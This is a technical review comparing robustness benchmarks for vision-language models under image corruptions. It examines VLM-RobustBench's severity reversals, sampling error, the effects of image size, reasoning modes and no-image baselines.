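- **Solarisation.** This normally inverts all values above a threshold, which at the low level is 200 out of 255. White paper turns black while black letters stay black, so printed text disappears except for its grey edges.

Saxena and colleagues contrast the damage from slight blur with the models' tolerance of strong compression, but their strongest compression is mild by ImageNet-C standards. Solarisation lowers scores by 5.6 points on average at its low level, but even that level is hardly a mild change for a picture with text.

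The underlying claim may still be true. Li, Tian and colleagues matched corruptions by eye and found that equally visible ones changed the outputs of vision models by very different amounts. *VLM-RobustBench* adds less to this evidence than the comparison in its title suggests, because it doesn't measure visibility. Asking people to rate how visible the corruption is in each of the 126 graded settings would allow a direct test.

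Across the whole set, the average drop does increase with severity. On MMBench it rises from 0.7 points at low severity to 1.9 at mid and 4.6 at high, and on MMMU-Pro from 0.4 to 0.9 to 1.7.

### Why glass blur hurts most at its lowest level

Glass blur is the clearest exception because its effect shrinks as the severity level rises. The ImageNet-C version smooths the image, swaps pixels with others a few places away, and smooths it again. The settings for *VLM-RobustBench* list only the smoothing strength. If the swapping distance is the same at every level, higher levels smooth away more of the disorder created by the swapping.

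The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If the disorder behaves like random noise in each pixel, a Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves a share of it equal to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}$$

where $w_{ij}$ are the weights with which the blur averages neighbouring pixels.

| Level | $\sigma$ in pixels | Disorder left after smoothing | Qwen3-VL drop | InternVL3.5 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
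| Low | 0.5 | 64% | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Mid | 0.9 | 31% | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| High | 1.3 | 22% | 4.1 | 7.1 |

At the low level, the image would then be sharp but its pixels scrambled, while at the high level it would look closer to an ordinary blur. People may find the blurred image worse because it looks less sharp, but the models do worse on the scrambled one.

This explanation is an inference from the list of settings, but other results support it. In ImageNet-C, the swapping distance grows with severity as well. When Usama and colleagues used those corruptions, LLaVA-1.5 did worse on GQA under the strongest glass blur than under the mildest. A model can therefore do worse under more severe glass blur when the amount of scrambling increases with severity.

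### How many reversals could be chance

Saxena and colleagues also count reversals, where the drop gets smaller as severity rises from low to mid or from mid to high. Of the 378 combinations of model and graded corruption, 114 (30.2%) had at least one reversal on MMBench and 212 (56.1%) had at least one on MMMU-Pro.

VLM-RobustBench argues that these reversals reflect true model behaviour and not sampling variance, because fixed random seeds make every corruption deterministic. But a fixed seed doesn't rule out sampling variance; it only ensures that a second run gives the same result. A different sample of questions, or a different noise pattern on the same pictures, could reverse the order of two close scores.

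For a single score, the sampling error is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. That is 1.1 points for 88% accuracy on 869 questions and 2.1 points for 36% on 532 (2.7 if the true number is 324). A drop has a smaller error, because it compares answers to the same questions and only the changed ones matter. With $F^+$ for the share of answers that turn from right to wrong and $F^-$ for the share that turn from wrong to right,

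$$\text{drop} = F^+ - F^-, \qquad \text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{F^+ + F^- - (F^+-F^-)^2}{n}}$$

The published averages give these errors for one model under one corruption:

| | $F^+$ | $F^-$ | Average drop (points) | Sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| MMBench, mid | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| MMBench, high | 6.3% | 1.8% | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.4 | 0.9 (1.1 with 324 questions) |
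| MMMU-Pro, mid | 3.2% | 2.3% | 0.9 | 1.0 (1.3) |
| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.7 | 1.2 (1.5) |

On MMMU-Pro, the average drop grows by only 0.5 points from low to mid severity and by 0.8 from mid to high. The error on each step is probably about 1 point, assuming that 5 or 6% of answers differ between neighbouring levels. Even if every corruption truly became more harmful by exactly these average amounts, chance would still produce a reversal in roughly half of the cases. If severity had no effect, five of the six possible orders of three scores would contain a reversal, which is 83% before allowing for ties. The observed reversal rate of 56.1% is therefore about what small real effects and noisy scores would produce.

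On MMBench, the average steps are larger than the error, so chance explains less. But 182 of the 378 mid-level results show a drop of at most one point. In most of these cases the low level is probably about as harmless, so chance decides their order. If chance reversed four in ten of them, it would explain 19 of the 30.2 percentage points. The remaining reversals include real ones such as glass blur, where the fall from low to high is about 3 points in both the Qwen and InternVL families.

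The full datasets are five times as large, so running them would cut the sampling error by more than half. Counting a reversal only when it exceeds the sampling error would also help, and would take less compute.

### Whether image patches explain the fragility

Saxena and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that the spatial fragility arises because most image encoders process a picture in small patches. Scrambling or warping the inside of a patch could produce a vector unlike those the model learned from, while a change in brightness leaves the edges within the patch in place.

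This explanation fits slight glass blur well, because swapping nearby pixels disturbs the fine detail inside a patch but leaves the scene recognisable. The worst corruptions are also nearly the same for every model family, as expected if the cause is a feature that all the encoders share.

Several other results fit less well. Colour inversion leaves every edge in place but lowers MMBench scores by 10.1 points, more than any geometric change except the vertical flip, upsampling and elastic distortion. Rotation and shear alter the content of patches, yet neither is among the five most harmful high-level corruptions for any model on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues attribute 38 of the 58 MMBench drops above 10 points (65.5%) to spatial and resampling changes, but nearly all of the 38 come from upsampling, elastic distortion, zoom blur and pixelation. Rotation, shear, affine and perspective changes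 together account for at most one.

Lost information could also explain the drop. Strong zoom blur smears the scene, and strong elastic distortion can bend letters and lines, so people might struggle with these pictures too. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to the models. The tests also don't include a model with a different kind of encoder, which might show the same weaknesses.

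Two experiments would help separate the explanations. One would compare shuffling pixels only within patches with shuffling them only across patch borders, keeping the amount of displacement the same. The other would place a probe after the image encoder, as in *Response Wide Shut?*. If glass blur hardly affected the probe's accuracy but made the written answers less accurate, the problem would lie after the encoder.

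### Chain-of-thought prompts and thinking models

Reasoning might help a model compensate for a damaged image. Saxena and colleagues compared three ways of using Qwen3-VL. In direct mode, the model gives only the letter of its choice. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the same model must reason step by step before answering. The Thinking versions are separate models trained to reason at length.

| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | Mean drop | MMMU-Pro, clean | Mean drop |
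|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| 4B, chain of thought | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| 4B, Thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| 8B, direct | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| 8B, chain of thought | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| 8B, Thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

On MMBench, the chain-of-thought prompt lowered clean accuracy and increased the drop under corruption for both model sizes. On MMMU-Pro it helped only the 8B model. The Thinking versions were the most accurate on average both with and without corruption, but their drops were no smaller overall. As in OCR-Robust, reasoning improved accuracy much more than retention.

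In the worst settings, the Thinking models lose most or all of this advantage. On MMMU-Pro, the strongest upsampling lowers the 8B Thinking model's score by 23.1 points to 26.9%. The direct model, which started almost 15 points lower, falls to about 26%. Mid-level upsampling reduces the 4B Thinking model to 24.4%, slightly below the direct model. These scores are close to the direct models' scores without the picture, 23.8% for the 8B and 24.4% for the 4B. Longer reasoning apparently can't replace visual information lost from the picture.

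The comparison has two weaknesses. The Thinking models used random sampling, so their answers could vary between runs even on the same picture. Saxena and colleagues also report no-image baselines only for direct mode, so the larger drops may simply mean that the Thinking models benefit more from the pictures to begin with.

### How much frontier models can answer without the image

The no-image baseline can be very high for stronger models. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks. They asked the questions in the usual way but without the pictures. The models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. They often described the missing picture in detail, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. In a separate test without images, one model gave a number plate for a car that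 didn't exist.

Asadi and colleagues report how many of the 1,730 four-option questions in MMMU-Pro three of the models answered correctly without images. The last two columns below show what a hypothetical 5-point drop from corruption would mean for each model.

| Model | With images | Without images | Visual gain (points) | Relative drop for 5 points | RCE for 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
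| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 7% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 | 7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 6% | 14% |

The three models would look equally robust by relative drop, but under RCE, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have lost about twice as much of its visual gain as Gemini 3 Pro.

An extreme case shows how misleading the accuracy drop can be by itself. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Corrupting the X-rays would not change its answers, so a benchmark that reported only the accuracy drop would rank it as perfectly robust.

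The no-image baseline depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse than when they left the image out without comment. It scored higher without the comment in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, and higher with it in five. Their usual prompts also named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images in a separate test. A model that replies that it can't see a picture gets no credit, which lowers its baseline and makes its visual gain look larger. Visual gains are therefore comparable only if the prompts are the same. *VLM-RobustBench* keeps the wording fixed, so its baseline seems to omit the image without comment.

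To remove questions that don't need the image, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the compared models got right without it. Only 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions remained. But many of the discarded questions may need the image, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If three models guess independently, all three are wrong on only $(3/4)^3 \approx 42\%$ of questions, so B-Clean would discard the other 58% because of lucky guesses.

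The selection also distorts the scores on the questions that remain. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope pictures, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. B-Clean keeps only questions that a model answered wrongly without the picture, so a model that gives the same answer with the picture is certain to be wrong. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores support only relative comparisons among the models used for the cleaning. A corruption test on such questions would also show larger drops than one on the full set, as Bench-C's selection does.

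Comparing individual answers would avoid discarding questions. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels each answer a model gives with an image by comparing it with the model's answer to the same question without the image. The label is only a proxy, since a model may reach the same answer by looking at the picture. A corruption benchmark could make the same comparison for answers that become wrong when the image is corrupted. If the wrong answer matches the one given without an image, the model probably relied on the text; otherwise, it more likely misread the corrupted image.

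## How the suites compare, and why their drops cannot be ranked on one scale

A worst drop of 34 points in one suite and an average drop of 4.9 points in another could come from equally fragile models, because the suites use different corruptions, strength settings, question types and scoring methods.

| Suite | Year | Corruption types | Severity levels | Tasks | Newest models tested | Score | Headline result |
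|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 2022 | 17 | 5 | captioning | BLIP-2, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 | relative drop in a caption metric | BLIP's CIDEr falls by 26% (printed as 30%) |
| MMCBench | 2024 | 29 | 2 | captioning | CogVLM, ShareGPT4V | sum of CLIP similarities | CogVLM leads with 857 out of 2,900 |
| Visual Robustness Benchmark | 2024 | 14 | 5 | open VQA | LLaVA-1.5 | VRE | relative drops of 9 to 12%, without PNP |
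| R-Bench | 2024 | 33 | 3 | multiple choice, open VQA, captioning | GPT-4o | absolute and relative robustness | GPT-4o leads with 63.5 and 49.1 out of 100 |
| TextVQA-C and GQA-C | 2025 | 19 | 5 | open VQA | LLaVA-1.5 | accuracy | strongest pixelation costs 12.5 and 17.5 points |
| MLLM-IC | 2025 | 40 | 5 | apparently multiple choice | Qwen2.5-VL, Gemini 2.0 Flash | accuracy by ability and corruption | average drop of 4.9 points |
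| Bench-C | 2025 | 19 | 5 | multiple choice | Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL (Qwen3-VL-Plus on 100 questions) | RAS and accuracy | drops of 4.0 to 11.5 points |
| MMD-Bench | 2026 | 16 | 3 | mostly multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | average benchmark score | Bagel loses 7.3 points at the hard level |
| OCR-Robust | 2026 | 5 | 3 | questions about text, charts and diagrams | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | CRI | average relative drops of 5.9% and 8.6% |
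| *VLM-RobustBench* | 2026 | 49 | 3 (seven types are on/off) | multiple choice | GPT-5.4-mini | RCE | drops of up to 34 points |

### The mix of corruptions sets the average

Most suites build their corruption lists around ImageNet-C. Qiu et al., Usama et al., and Bench-C use all 15 of its main corruption types, and the Visual Robustness Benchmark uses 11. Among the other suites, R-Bench and MMD-Bench add transmission errors such as swapped blocks, MMCBench adds jigsaws and cutouts, and VLM-RobustBench adds flips, resampling and watermarks.

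A suite's mean accuracy drop depends on how many corruptions of each kind it includes. If five corruptions lower accuracy by 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 points, the mean drop is 8 points. If the developers add five colour changes that leave accuracy unchanged, the mean drop falls to 4 points, although the model's answers on the original five are the same as before.

Real results also depend on which corruptions are averaged and how they are weighted. In the Visual Robustness Benchmark, LLaVA-7B loses 7.8 points on average over 14 corruptions. Averaging only the seven most harmful would give 11.7 points, and only the seven mildest 4.0. In MLLM-IC, the average drop over all corruptions is 4.9 points, but giving its nine corruption groups equal weight raises it to 5.5, and leaving out the colour and geometric groups raises it to 6.6. Colour also has a large share in VLM-RobustBench, where ten of the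 42 graded types change colour or tone and only four add noise.

The mix can also reverse the order of two models. These are accuracy drops in points, calculated from the errors that Ishmam and colleagues list for two of their older models:

| Corruptions averaged | ViLT | VLE |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of noise | 8.0 | 14.2 |
| Snow, brightness, contrast, saturation, splatter | 6.7 | 4.9 |

ViLT looks far more robust than VLE in a suite made up mostly of noise, but less robust in one made up mostly of weather and colour changes. Both rankings are valid, but only the noise results matter to a user with a noisy camera.

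### Severity levels and image size

Qiu et al., Usama et al. and Sui et al. follow the ImageNet-C severity scale, while Ishmam et al. combined settings from ImageNet-C and imgaug. MMCBench's "light" and "heavy" levels have no published definition. The other suites set their own levels. OCR-Robust's are based on LPIPS distance, VLM-RobustBench's on what looked increasingly severe, and MLLM-IC's partly on what people can still recognise.

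R-Bench comes closest to a human scale, since its levels describe how people perceive the damage. But the five people who took the test scored about 67 at every level. No suite in the table reports setting its levels by how many questions people get wrong. A level defined that way, such as a 5-point drop in human score, would mean the same for blur as for noise, but it would require human answers for every corruption and question set.

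Image size changes the strength of a corruption even when two suites use identical parameters. ImageNet-C's settings suit its own images, which are 224 pixels wide and high. Many of them are distances in pixels, and the pictures in VQA datasets are often several times larger. Many models then resize the picture before encoding it. If a corruption blurs a picture of width $W$ with radius $r$ and the model resizes it to width $W'$, the blur that reaches the encoder has the radius

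$$r' = r\cdot\frac{W'}{W}$$

Noise also weakens, because shrinking the width and height by a factor of $k$ averages about $k^2$ pixels into one, which divides the standard deviation of independent noise by $k$. The next table shows what reaches an encoder with a 336 by 336 pixel input, such as LLaVA-1.5's. The noise setting is the strongest in ImageNet-C, and the others are the strongest in *VLM-RobustBench*.

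| Corruption | Picture 224 pixels wide | Picture 1,344 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, radius 5 pixels | radius 7.5 | radius 1.25 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.38 | up to 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| Pixelation to 20% of the width | 45 pixels of detail across | 269 pixels of detail across |
| Zoom blur, enlargement by 10% | smear of 17 pixels at the edge | smear of 17 pixels at the edge |
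| Brightness, multiplied by 0.1 | unchanged | unchanged |

Noise added to the large picture at ImageNet-C's severity 5 is only about as strong as severity 1 after resizing, assuming that resizing averages neighbouring pixels and ignoring clipping. Pixelation keeps the same fraction of the pixels across each picture's width, but a fifth of the large picture's width is still nearly enough pixels for this encoder. *VLM-RobustBench* also adds watermarks with letters of up to 72 pixels, which would fill a third of a small picture's height and about a twentieth of a large one's.

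A model that processes images at their original size receives the full blur and noise. The same corrupted file can therefore be a harder test for one model than for another.

Image size may explain why two groups disagree about pixelation. ImageNet-C's five levels reduce the width to 60, 50, 40, 30 and 25%. The photographs in VQAv2 are typically 640 pixels wide:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
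| Detail left in a 640-pixel photograph (pixels across) | 384 | 320 | 256 | 192 | 160 |
| Detail left in a 224-pixel copy | 134 | 112 | 90 | 67 | 56 |
| LLaVA-7B's drop on VQAv2 (points) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.6 |

If Ishmam and colleagues used these settings on full-size photographs, LLaVA-7B's score didn't drop until pixelation removed detail that its encoder could have used. Usama and colleagues found an 11.5-point drop on GQA at severity 1. That would make sense if their code first reduced each picture to 224 pixels, because pixelation would then leave only 134 pixels of detail. Neither paper gives the image sizes needed to confirm this.

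### What resolution alone costs

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from R-Bench's, measures how much a smaller picture matters by itself. The team shrank the pictures for 1,200 questions to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels on the longer edge down to 112. They started with 69,840 questions that had large, sharp pictures and discarded those that two strong models could both answer without the picture. People then selected 200 questions for each of six abilities, from coarse perception to mathematics and reading text.

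These are the accuracies, in per cent, at five of the 12 sizes:

| Model | Handling of large pictures | 112 | 224 | 448 | 672 | 1,344 | Drop from 1,344 to 224 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | original size | 36.2 | 44.5 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 15.4 |
| Kimi-VL | original size | 36.9 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 15.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | cut into tiles | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 58.5 | 14.9 |
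| InternVL2.5 | cut into tiles | 40.3 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 9.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | cut into tiles | 42.0 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 4.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | fixed size | 33.3 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not public | 42.0 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 42.3 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 9.3 |

Shrinking the pictures to ImageNet-C's size lowers the eight models' scores by about 11 points on average, more than twice MLLM-IC's average drop under 40 corruptions. Shrinking them to 672 pixels wide, half the original width, lowers scores by only about 2 points. A suite that shrinks its pictures before corrupting them should therefore shrink the clean ones too, or part of the drop it attributes to corruption will come from low resolution. Low resolution would probably lower scores less on ordinary questions, since *Res-Bench* selected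 large pictures and questions that need them.

Li and colleagues conclude that models that process images at their original size are more accurate but less robust than models that cut them into tiles. MiniCPM-o doesn't fit this pattern, because it uses tiles but its performance drops almost as much as that of the two models that use the original size.

Their measure of instability also needs care. The absolute continuous error (ACE) adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, whether accuracy rises or falls:

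$$\mathrm{ACE} = \sum_{i=1}^{11}\left|A_{i+1}-A_i\right|$$

If accuracy never falls as the picture gets larger, ACE equals the accuracy at the largest size minus the accuracy at the smallest. MiniCPM-o improves at nearly every step and never gets worse, so its ACE of 0.222, one of the highest of the eight models, comes entirely from making good use of extra detail. Qwen2.5-VL has the worst ACE (0.299), but 0.237 of that is steady improvement and only 0.062 is fluctuation. Corruption drops have the same bias against models that use fine detail.

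Image size can affect accuracy even when the amount of detail stays the same. When Li and colleagues surrounded small pictures with white padding, accuracy peaked at a moderate size and declined with more padding.

### Multiple choice, captions and conversations

Since 2025 most of the suites have relied on multiple-choice questions, which are easy to grade. But the options help the model. If a blurred animal could be a dog or a horse, the question is easy when only one of them is listed, and a user who asks "What is this?" gives no list. Multiple-choice accuracy may therefore understate how much corruption hurts performance on open-ended questions.

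None of the table's suites from 2025 or later tests captioning. Captions still appear in work on adversarial attacks. For example, the appendix of *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) covers common corruptions on COCO captions and two VQA datasets. The paper finds that two image encoders trained on attacked images resist corruption better than earlier robust encoders. All of these encoders were specially trained, so the result doesn't show that the two are better than an ordinary encoder.

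None of the ten suites includes follow-up questions, so they don't measure what a model does after its first error. A model that misreads a price on a blurred receipt may calculate a total from it, or may correct itself when the user asks it to look again. R-Bench's pairs of clean and corrupted pictures would suit a test with follow-up questions, since a developer could add the same question to both pictures in a pair.

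### The results in common units

The next table restates one result from each suite as an accuracy drop in percentage points and as a relative drop. A dash means that the published data don't supply the figure or that the drop is in CIDEr points, which aren't percentages. The drops come from unrounded values.

| Suite | Result | Clean | Corrupted | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Share of visual gain lost |
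|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | BLIP, CIDEr | 133.3 | 98.6 | – | 26% | – |
| MMCBench | CogVLM, out of 2,900 | – | 857 | – | – | – |
| Visual Robustness Benchmark | mean of five models, without PNP | 76.9% | 68.7% | 8.3 | 10.7% | – |
| R-Bench | GPT-4o, absolute robustness | – | 63.5 | – | – | – |
| TextVQA-C | LLaVA-1.5, strongest pixelation | 57.5% | 45% | 12.5 | 22% | – |
| MLLM-IC | mean of 11 models | 65.0% | 60.1% | 4.9 | 7.5% | – |
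| Bench-C | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.7% | 55.2% | 11.5 | 17.2% | – |
| MMD-Bench | Bagel, hard level | 66.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 | 10.9% | – |
| OCR-Robust | GPT-5.2, first part | 74.7% | 68.1% | 6.6 | 8.9% | – |
| *VLM-RobustBench* | mean of nine models, MMBench | 88.2% | 85.6% | 2.5 | 2.9% | 5.5% |

The rows aren't comparable even though they share a unit. Qwen2.5-VL 7B is the clearest example because several groups tested it. It lost 6.8 points in MLLM-IC and 11.5 in Bench-C, and Parikh and colleagues measured a loss of 19.9 points in a version they had trained further as a control. MLLM-IC averages over many mild corruption types and all five severity levels, Bench-C selected questions that are sensitive to corruption, and Parikh and colleagues' figure covers only severity 5 and includes several text-reading tasks. The average of these three drops would not describe any situation a user might face.

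*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* can't go in the table because it measures the loss only from severity 1 to severity 5, as Malik and colleagues did.

The suites' own scores are even harder to compare. For example, RCE means ACE divided by average accuracy in *Res-Bench*, but the share of visual gain lost in *VLM-RobustBench*. Sui and colleagues caution that the option probabilities behind RAS are meant for comparing a model with itself and are not calibrated across model families, which is a reason to distrust small gaps in their ranking of 13 models.

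Scores from the same formula are hard to compare if the reference model changes. *VLM-RobustBench* also reports the mean corruption error (mCE) from ImageNet-C, but on MMBench it replaces AlexNet with Gemma 3 12B as the reference. Qwen3-VL 30B has an mCE of 62.9%. Its clean error is 9.3% and Gemma's is 14.7%, a ratio of 63.3%, so the corruptions barely changed the ratio between the two models' errors. On MMMU-Pro, where the reference is Molmo2 8B, the same Qwen model has an mCE of 89.0%, but the higher figure doesn't mean that it is less robust there.

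### Where the suites agree

Zoom blur is among the most harmful corruptions wherever a suite reports it separately. It ranked first for BLIP's captions, second in the Visual Robustness Benchmark and third at high severity on MMBench in *VLM-RobustBench*. On MMMU-Pro, strong zoom blur removed 78% of the average visual gain, more than any other setting. The effect was this large even though the zoom setting in *VLM-RobustBench* goes up to only 0.10, apparently a third of the enlargement at ImageNet-C's severity 5.

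Brightness changes lower accuracy only slightly. *VLM-RobustBench* reports that its strongest darkening lowers accuracy by an average of 1.6 points for nine models and 4.0 points for the three Qwen models. The second figure is probably too high, because only about 3% of the Qwen models' answers changed from right to wrong in that setting, and the drop can't be larger than that. The suites' agreement that brightness changes are mild applies only to changes made in software by multiplying pixel values. Taking a photograph in the dark also adds noise and motion blur.

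These two findings may recur because neither corruption depends on image size, so different groups ran much the same test even on different images.

Model size is a weak predictor of robustness. MMCBench, the Visual Robustness Benchmark and OCR-Robust all found small or inconsistent differences between larger and smaller versions of the same system. For *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena and colleagues fitted a line for each model family to show how the mean drop changes when the number of parameters grows tenfold:

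| Family | Models | MMBench (points) | MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 3 | −0.4 | +3.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Molmo2 | 2 | −1.0 | −1.7 |

Larger models lose slightly less in five of the six cases, but the evidence is weak. Molmo's perfect fit is meaningless because it has only two data points, which a line always fits, and the largest Qwen model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

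### Where they conflict

Glass blur was the mildest of 17 corruptions for BLIP's captions, the most harmful of the ten listed for LLaVA with the CLIP encoder, and the most harmful low-level corruption in *VLM-RobustBench*. Picture size probably explains part of the disagreement, since glass blur moves pixels by a fixed distance whatever the size of the picture. The suites also use different programs to apply the blur.

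Shot noise is the most damaging corruption type in the Visual Robustness Benchmark, but noise ranks only fourth of nine groups in MLLM-IC, and Saxena and colleagues count it among the distortions that models often handle well. The most likely reason for these differences is that the noise strengths differ. *VLM-RobustBench* uses much weaker Gaussian noise than ImageNet-C, while the shot noise in the Visual Robustness Benchmark was probably stronger than ImageNet-C's. Resizing can weaken noise further. The effect also varies by model. The strongest shot noise in *VLM-RobustBench* lowers Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen family's by only 5.1. A claim that multimodal models are or aren't robust to noise should therefore specify both the noise level and the model.

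### How far the suites cover frontier models

The newest proprietary model in these suites is GPT-5.4-mini, a small model tested in the ICML 2026 edition of *VLM-RobustBench*. OCR-Robust tests GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, but only on text, charts and diagrams. Four of the ten suites tested no model newer than 2023. No suite since R-Bench includes a Claude model.

Cost is one likely reason. The full *VLM-RobustBench* takes about 189,000 requests for each model. OCR-Robust, which includes the most recent full-size proprietary model, needs only about 13,000. All of these proprietary models have successors, so the published drops describe earlier generations. A developer testing a new model could start with a small set of zoom blur, glass blur and noise at several strengths, state the image size, and include a run without images.
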